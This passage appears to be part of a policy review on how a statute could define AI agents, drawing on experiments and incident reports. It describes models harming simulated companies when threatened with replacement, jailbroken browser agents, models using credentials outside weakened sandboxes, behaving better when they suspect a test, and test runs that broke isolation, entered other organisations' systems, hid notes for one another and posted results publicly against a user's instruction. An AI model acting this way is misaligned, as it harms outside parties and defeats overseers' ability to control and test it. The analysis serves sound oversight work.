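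They nevertheless accept that the measures may be useful if people state the assumptions behind them, and a regulator can work within that limit. It may be enough for an inspector to test the coding agent for particular behaviour, such as continuing to work after an order to stop, without discovering all its goals. The test has to create conditions where that behaviour would help the agent finish its task because, as the case without cheese shows, a test that offers no opportunity to misbehave will find nothing. Inspectors will also miss any goal they did not think to test for, however the statute is worded.

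Frame-dependence therefore defeats a definition that leaves the boundary, the environment or the time scale open, but a law can specify all three. Frame-dependence is a stronger objection to any definition that requires a finding about what the system's goal really is.

Some researchers reject the idea that agency depends on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explaining it, this is good evidence that the system is one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls tests based only on behaviour circular because they use behaviour as both the evidence for agency and its definition. Ohmura and colleagues similarly object that predicting a system's behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. A law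 can leave the philosophical question open, but mechanisms matter in practice because inspectors can test a system in only some of the conditions it will meet, and knowing how it works inside would help them predict its behaviour in the rest.

### What a regulator could measure

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues that there is a growing need to control the level of agency in systems built on language models. To do this, a regulator would need something it can measure at a reasonable cost.

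Information about a system's reach is the easiest to obtain. Access records show which accounts, files and services it can change, and usage figures show how many people it affects. *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that a language model used only by its developers has far less influence than one available to millions of people. Measuring reach doesn't require a theory of goals, but it doesn't distinguish the transfer agent from a payroll program with access to the same bank account.

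Tests of adaptation cost more because the inspector needs a working copy of the system in a closed environment with realistic tools. Suppose the inspector prepares 10 unexpected changes and runs the system 20 times with each change and 20 times without it, or 400 runs in all. At ten seconds a run, testing the transfer agent takes a little over an hour. At ten hours a run, testing the coding agent takes 4,000 hours of machine time, though many copies can run at once. Building a convincing imitation of a company's servers would probably cost more than the computing.

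Shorter runs may sometimes be enough. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. As they put it, an agent aiming at next week must also be aiming at tomorrow. An inspector could therefore look at what the coding agent has set up after one hour. The theorem holds only if the inspector's description of the intermediate state covers every route to the outcome, including any script the agent has scheduled on another server.

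The complete causal algorithm is practical only for very small systems. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms. If each had just two settings, testing every combination would take 6 × 2^5 = 192 experiments, each repeated enough times to estimate a probability. With twenty variables and mechanisms in total, it would take more than ten million. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist, but a company's network has far more than twenty variables.

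MEG is also hard to calculate outside small simulations. The inspector must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so logs of past behaviour are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be infeasible for complex environments.

Identifying a system's actual goal is the least realistic option. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can identify the goal in principle if the observer sees everything, the system pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments freely. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

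Reading goals directly from a model's weights is not yet an alternative. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than guessing. Xu and Rivera had more success with a language model's activations, the values it computes while running, but their classifier only had to recognise which of several training methods had been used.

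## Controlled experiments: run length, goals and access to tools

A regulator who cannot read a system's goal from its weights can still change one condition and observe how the system behaves. Researchers have done this for several of the candidate criteria, though usually to answer other questions. Some experiments measure capability, meaning what a system manages to do, and others measure how often it does something harmful. A criterion that greatly affects one of these measures can have little effect on the other.

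### Run length

The best-known figures on long-running agents come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent runs.

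METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each task to an AI agent in six separate runs. Most scoring is automatic, but reviewers check runs in which the agent may have gamed the test. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is:

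- P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has a horizon of about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. These estimates give a β of about 1.4. With that β, the curve predicts success on about 96% of five-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks.

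METR explicitly says that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might therefore take two hours to finish a task that takes a person eight. If a statute covered systems "capable of operating for eight hours without human intervention", the horizon would not establish whether a product was covered.

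METR does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or machines could do the problems in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The coding agent's migration is long in this sense. The week-long proof search may not be, if it mostly tries independent approaches that a larger cluster could have finished in an afternoon. But a proof in which every step builds on the last would count as long, so dependence between steps does not separate agents from long computations either.

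Time horizons have grown quickly. The table combines METR's own figures with those from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data; *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR; and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news article by Faisal that cites The Information. The estimates come from different versions of the task suite, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

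| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | *The Ineliminable Anchor* |
| o3 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

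Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal reports the latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, from METR's November 2026 update. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that such progress is becoming harder to measure.

Long tasks are scarce, and few people have been timed on them. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for only five of those. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, it had warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The newer suite has longer tasks, but most of their human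 times are also estimates, according to Faisal.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. In the statistical reanalysis, the time humans need for a task tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship has a notable kink between two and 30 minutes.

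A horizon also depends on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible, which would lower the internal figures. Naam responds to this objection. Still, we should expect a gap in this direction, because METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, while office work often has neither property.

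A legal threshold based on horizons would therefore need an official task suite that is replaced every year or so. It would also regulate the wrong thing, because the horizon describes a model's skill when METR connects it to tools, and the model has the same skill when a company uses it only as a chatbot. Paying an invoice takes a person a few minutes, which is within the horizon of nearly every model in the table, so the threshold would have to be very low to cover the transfer agent.

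### Errors in long runs

Duration could still matter if running for longer changed how a system fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different attempts. They split error into two parts:

- Error = bias² + variance
- Error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer. Variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a coding agent's work must pass two automatic tests, and over many attempts it passes half the tests overall. If it always passes the first test and always fails the second, the error is 0.5, all of it bias, and incoherence is 0. If it passes each test in a random half of its attempts, the error is still 0.5, but 0.25 of that is variance, so incoherence is 0.5.

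The study used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. For most of them, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question. Incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where they measured it.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so the pattern could reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each software repair at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although average accuracy was similar in both groups, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

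But that comparison does not show that length causes incoherence. The model determined the length of each attempt, so an attempt may have been long because something had already gone wrong. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This test is closer to an experiment on run length because they controlled the budget, and its result points the other way. The researchers describe the effect as small compared with the natural variation, and suggest that bigger budgets help because models use them to backtrack and correct mistakes.

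Other work also suggests that past errors matter more than elapsed time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate at later steps for models that answered without extended reasoning, while Qwen3 with reasoning switched on stayed relatively accurate at the hundredth turn. However, according to a summary in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business found that even capable models could fail catastrophically in deployments of more than 20 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models process).

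Repeated attempts are a much better remedy for a long computation than for an agent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. The proof search can similarly make many attempts and keep whichever one the checker accepts. The coding agent cannot do this with an action such as deleting a customer's records, which takes effect the first time.

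The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias shrank faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

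That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Bias can be measured only where there is a known right answer, and the researchers believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The models are also several generations old. For a legal definition, though, it is enough to know that an agent can do serious damage without a stable goal. A statute that covered only agents that consistently pursue a goal would leave out some of the accidents it was meant to prevent, and an inspector who watches one run could miss them too.

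### Goal maintenance

Two studies from 2025 tested how firmly language models hold to a goal someone has given them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

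- GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result)

In one task the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model can build 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that builds the tallest tower it can scores 1, even if that tower is short. Maximum entropy goal-directedness differs mainly in that it gives a lower score to a system that tries and fails. Rajcic and Søgaard, who are generally sceptical of such measures, accept that separating willingness from ability could in theory avoid some of their counterexamples.

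The researchers estimated the model's ability by testing each part of a task separately. Block heights varied between 5 and 10 cm, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder would measure several times. They first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then used its typical errors to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured as carefully as it had in that test. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

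The researchers ran eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Models usually fell short by taking too few measurements when measuring was only the first stage of a larger job. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

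The main results exclude reasoning models, which were difficult to test systematically because they often invented the environment's replies. The researchers also dropped runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, although a model that strays from its task is a natural example of weak goal-directedness. As a legal test, the score would share a flaw with maximum entropy goal-directedness, because a payroll program would again receive the maximum, above most of the language models.

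Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every simulated quarter, the agent read an update and bought or sold shares. Some runs added pressure towards a competing goal, such as news of rivals' profits or emails from dissatisfied stakeholders. None of these messages instructed the agent to change its goal.

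The main drift score is the fraction of the budget an agent invests according to its goal without pressure, minus the fraction it invests that way under pressure. If the fraction drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, where the agent fails to sell shares that no longer suit its goal. Arike and colleagues averaged each score over 20 runs and counted any shift toward the goal as zero drift.

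When given only a plain statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. This difference suggests that the models' preferences had some influence, but preferences cannot fully explain the drift because it went in both directions. Telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

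In another part of the experiment, the researchers controlled how long each phase of the run lasted. They told the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal, then return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the temporary phase, the more the agents drifted, although the amount varied widely between models. Arike and colleagues found evidence that models become more prone to continue patterns as their context, the text they are working from, gets longer. An agent that has bought oil shares for many quarters has a long record of those purchases in its context.

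If that explanation is right, drift depends on how much history an agent can see, and hours of running time are a poor measure of that. The scheduled assistant runs for only a few minutes at a time, but its saved notes could carry a habit between runs for months. A coding agent whose scaffolding regularly clears old material from the prompt might drift less in ten hours than the assistant does in a week. Nobody has shown this for current models, and the four in the study are now old.

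Holding to a goal can also lead a model to cause harm. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. In some versions, the company's new direction conflicted with the assigned goal. In others, the company planned to replace the model. Models from every developer harmed the company or its staff in at least some of these cases. They almost never did so when there was neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement. Instructions not to cause particular kinds of harm reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. The scenarios left the models few acceptable ways to succeed, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs in real workplaces.

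Whether an agent should keep to its goal depends on whether someone with authority has changed it, which is why the two lines of research seem to conflict. In the investment simulation, an agent that gave in to stakeholders' emails had drifted, because nobody entitled to change the goal had changed it. In some of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the company had changed the goal, so an agent that refused to accept the new direction was misaligned. A law that treated firm pursuit of a goal as a sign of danger would penalise the fund manager that ignored the pressure, even though it behaved better than one that gave in. A usable criterion has to mention who may change the goal and whether the system complies when they do.

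### Access to tools

The cleanest way to test the effect of environmental interaction is to compare how one model behaves as a chatbot with how it behaves when it has tools. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) reports this comparison for 100 harmful requests that involve a web browser. Models that refused such requests in conversation generally did not refuse them as browser agents. These models are old, and developers have since trained newer ones specifically to work with tools, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. Still, the comparison shows that the results of safety tests on a chatbot do not necessarily apply to an agent built on the same model, so a regulator has to test the system in the form people will use.

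Anthropic's recent tests instead compare different models with similar access. Anthropic weakened a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, to see whether its models would go beyond it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

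| Model | Scenarios with outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 crossed the boundary more than twelve times as often as its successor, although both models had much the same opportunity to do so. Access made the behaviour possible, but how often it happened depended on the model, presumably on its training.

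A definition based on access alone would put all three models in the same class. That is probably right for deciding which systems a law covers. A company can quickly replace the model inside an agent, and it would be strange if a coding agent with the same credentials moved in and out of the law's scope with each update. Coverage based on measured behaviour would also exempt systems that did well on a test, including those that did well by luck. But access alone is not enough to decide how strict the duties should be, since a model with a 39% rate needs much tighter supervision than one with a 3% rate.

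Even the lower rate matters for a system in wide use. If an agent met 50 such situations, each with an independent 3.1% chance, it would have about a 79% chance of going beyond its boundary at least once. This overstates the risk in ordinary work, because real tasks seldom present openings like those in a deliberately weakened sandbox. But it shows why an agent's access should stay narrow even when its model has a good record.

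### Self-initiated action and test awareness

Self-initiated action has hardly been tested. In all of these experiments, a researcher starts the run and supplies the task. Some agents then do things nobody asked for, as in the simulated companies, so self-initiated action is sometimes a result. But no experiment here varies it while holding everything else fixed.

Researchers could test whether self-initiation adds a risk of its own by running two copies of the scheduled assistant with the same model, notes and permissions. One would start every hour and choose its own task. The other would act only when a person asked, and the person would request whatever task the first copy had just chosen, to keep the workload equal. If the first copy still took more actions that its owner would not have approved, that would be evidence that self-initiation adds risk. If the two behaved alike, the danger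 would be that nobody had a chance to object to the choice of task, and a rule about approval would address that more directly than a rule about agents.

Results on harmful behaviour are also less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. Lynch and colleagues found that a Claude model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

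Suppose a model believes that 96% of scenarios are tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. If its measured misbehaviour rate is 3.1%, it misbehaved in more than three-quarters of the scenarios it believed were real, since 0.031 / 0.04 is about 0.78. The fall from 39% to 3.1% therefore may not reflect an equal fall in risk. This calculation is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the two percentages come from different tests and considering that a scenario might be a test is weaker than believing it is one.

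*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with other objectives may find good behaviour useful. A model's awareness that it is being tested therefore weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. A model that uses outside credentials in a sandbox has shown that it can and sometimes will do so, whatever it believed about the situation, but one that leaves them alone may only have noticed the sandbox. This problem affects time horizons less, though a model could still deliberately underperform.

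## Deployed agents and long runs: what has been observed

Records of everyday use are less affected by test awareness, because most people run agents to do real work. These records can show what agents do and how people supervise them, but they seldom establish which feature of an agent caused a harm, because nobody varies one condition while holding the rest fixed.

### How long coding agents work alone

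Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from this interface but could not link them into sessions. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the data by hand, so a Claude model classified it.

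Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, and it later fell somewhat.

The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. If so, run length depends partly on the user, which makes it awkward to include in a definition of the software.

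A rule that covered only runs longer than an hour would have missed at least 999 of every 1,000 turns, although the agent can also edit files and run commands in short turns. Short turns also add up. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions and reported that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Both datasets contain only interactive sessions, so they may underrepresent runs like the coding agent's ten-hour migration.

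By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That works reasonably well for code, which people can test before they release it, but not for a payment that completes in ten seconds and leaves little time to step in.

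The company concludes that laws should not require human approval of every action. Such a law would slow down the product it sells, so independent data is needed, though the argument may still be right. The company's own figures on other companies' agents are less reassuring. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. The 0.8% is a share of calls, not tasks, so it is compatible with an irreversible step in most runs. For example, a run of 125 calls with one irreversible step has a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic acknowledges that long sequences of file edits are overrepresented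 in the sample. The transfer agent, by contrast, might make only three calls, one of them irreversible.

Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions.

| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| System health checks at periodic wake-ups | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
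| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

In these examples, the most autonomous actions are the least risky. Anthropic picked the examples from the extremes of each scale, so they do not show that autonomy and risk are unrelated in general. But an agent can evidently score high on one and low on the other, which is enough to make autonomy a poor substitute for risk in a statute.

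All of this evidence comes from one company's models over a few months, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Anthropic cannot tell whether a trade was real or simulated, and it believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests. Its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic never sees it. The data may therefore overstate or understate human involvement, and nobody outside the company can easily check by how much.

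### What developers publish about their agents

A survey of many companies avoids the bias of a single one but provides much less information about each product. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened 95 candidates for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and documented 30 widely used agents, with 45 items of information on each. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

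To decide what counted as an agent, they required four properties:

- *Autonomy*: it can do most of a task independently, though it may need a person for critical decisions.
- *Goal complexity*: it can take a high-level goal and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- *Environmental interaction*: it can write to a computer and choose its own tools.
- *Generality*: it can handle vague instructions and new tasks.

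None of these conditions concerns running time. The payroll program fails because it cannot choose its tools. The transfer agent could make exactly three calls, to read the invoice, look up the account and send the money, but it fails on generality if it can only pay invoices. A general-purpose agent with the same bank access would qualify. The researchers wanted the list to select influential products and did not offer it as a legal definition. In a legal definition, the generality condition would leave a serious gap.

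The 30 products fall into three groups. Twelve are chat applications, many of which stop after each set of actions and wait for the user. Five are browser agents. Some, including Perplexity's Comet, continue until the task is finished and give the user little chance to step in. The remaining 13 are business platforms, where staff set up an agent in advance. An event such as a new email or a changed database record can start the agent. For six products, the researchers found that agents can then work without human involvement.

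Event-triggered agents are hard to classify by whether they initiate their own actions, because an event starts the run without anyone asking for the work at that moment. If the trigger is an incoming email, a stranger can start a run and also supply text for the model to read. The initiative then lies partly with anyone who can send a message, so an inspector would learn more from a list of possible triggers than from a ruling on whether the agent acts spontaneously.

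Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only four products had a published safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, and 23 had no information on testing by outsiders. A company with a blank entry may still have run tests, but regulators could not use the public record to apply a definition based on test results. Four products that run autonomously also have no documented way to stop an agent, and some business platforms can only stop all agents at once.

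### Assistants that wake on a schedule

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that drew wide attention in early 2026, closely resembles the scheduled assistant. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a page of its documentation, describes "periodic agent turns" in which the model can raise anything that needs attention. marketmai's *OpenClaw Cron + Heartbeat* sets out the steps:

1. Every 30 minutes by default, the software sends the model a standard prompt.
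2. The model reads a checklist stored in a file.
3. It acts on any item that needs attention, or returns a code meaning that nothing does.
4. The software keeps a record of the state for the next wake-up.

A separate scheduler runs jobs at fixed times, such as an 8 a.m. briefing. The system stores its memory in text files. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user reports that the system updates these files on its own. One file contained a "strategic decision filter" that the user had never dictated, which the agent had apparently worked out by observing the user.

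The wake-up therefore works like the timer that starts a payroll run. Unlike payroll software, the model then chooses what to do, based partly on notes it wrote. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that a later version replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own prompt and run history. A statute about agents that "wake themselves" might have covered the old version but not the new one, although an owner could set up the same hourly check in either.

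The main warnings about OpenClaw, including Huawei Cloud's, concern its broad permissions. The project's introduction leaves the owner to set up a sandbox and tells users to treat incoming messages as untrusted. An attacker who hijacks such an assistant gains the same access whether a timer or a person started the run.

The security incidents that Staufer and colleagues documented were concentrated in browser agents and involved prompt injection. Browser agents typically start when a user asks for something, so self-initiation is clearly not necessary for this kind of harm. It also seems insufficient, since the health checks in Anthropic's data combined high autonomy with almost no risk.

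Waking on a schedule can make broad permissions more dangerous. An assistant that wakes every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, often while its owner is asleep. If it reads new mail each time, an attacker's hidden instructions can reach it without the owner asking for anything, and often with nobody watching. An assistant that can only read a single calendar could do little harm on the same schedule. This reasoning is based on how the software works, because nobody has counted how many harms began with a timer and how many with a request.

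### Long runs that produced mathematics

Some of the longest and most capable runs of 2026 were in mathematics, and they resembled the proof search more than any agent. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, used a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. Swayne (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the result came on the third day of a run. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想* that the system then improved the proof twice, and that the model wrote the draft paper and the formal proof. One employee reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it.

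OpenAI ran a larger project, posting 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That is as little human direction as any deployed agent receives. Both projects would count as highly agentic if judged by running time and independence, but hardly anyone would want a law on agents to treat them like an assistant with access to a bank account.

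One possible reason is that people can check the output. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) came with a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, also accepts the result as settled. But only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts included such code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error. The mistake did little harm because papers, unlike many payments, can be withdrawn.

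Lean checks only the proof, not the run that produced it, so it would accept a correct proof from a program that had also copied files from a neighbouring company's server. This limit matters for the definition because a checkable output protects people who rely on the answer, but not people the program affects while producing it.

The lack of outside effects seems to be the better explanation. PSI describes a run on its own infrastructure that produced a proof. The run did use electricity and computing capacity, and the published theorem changed what researchers know. Someone applying a test based on outside effects can ignore the resource use as an ordinary part of computing and attribute the change in knowledge to the people who decided to publish.

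OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives good evidence that the model was not the reason these runs had so few outside effects. OpenAI had designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. When staff used the same model for other tasks, it sometimes acted outside its sandbox.

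In one case, a model was asked to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries used it.

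The same model produced a proof in one setting and acted publicly without authorisation in another. A definition based on outside effects can distinguish the two runs, at least while the restrictions hold, but one based on the model or the number of hours it can work would treat them alike.

OpenAI regards persistence as a risk because repeated attempts give a model more chances to find a weakness. It also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training on this problem helped. This supports the idea that a run's history affects drift more than its length in hours does. After pausing access, the company added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. A legal test that examined actions one at a time would have the same weakness as the older safeguards.

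### Test runs that entered other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, in which its models left an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff had intended the runs to be offline and separate. The models got round the isolation, exchanged messages through a shared internal server and searched outside systems for answers to their test questions. They had fewer safeguards than public products because the company wanted to measure their full abilities.

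Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that in September Google disclosed a similar case involving three companies.

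The incidents bear on all four criteria, though not always as one would expect.

**Persistence.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages. Most of the harmful activity came from runs that used an exceptional amount of reasoning. As in the experiments on errors, the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate. OpenAI points to the lack of a safe way to give up, which an instruction on when to stop would address more directly than a time limit.

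The models also kept information between runs by leaving notes on the shared server, a form of memory that no developer had given them. An inspector who relied on the design documents would have recorded that the runs kept no state and could not communicate.

**Goal maintenance.** Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models kept to their assigned task but were mistaken about where they were. In OpenAI's case, some models set their own tasks aside to help the group and adopted goals from one another's messages. Outsiders suffered a break-in in both cases, so whether a model keeps to its goal does not distinguish the dangerous runs.

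People started every run, but OpenAI describes the dangerous actions that followed as ones "that no human directed". A criterion of self-initiated action excludes all of these incidents if it applies to whole runs. If it applies to each step, it includes them, but it also includes every choice that a tool loop makes without human approval.

The **environmental interaction** criterion fits best, since the harm began when the models could change other people's systems. But it did not fit on the day the tests started if judged by the operators' beliefs, because they thought they were running something close to a long computation whose only result would be an answer to a test question.

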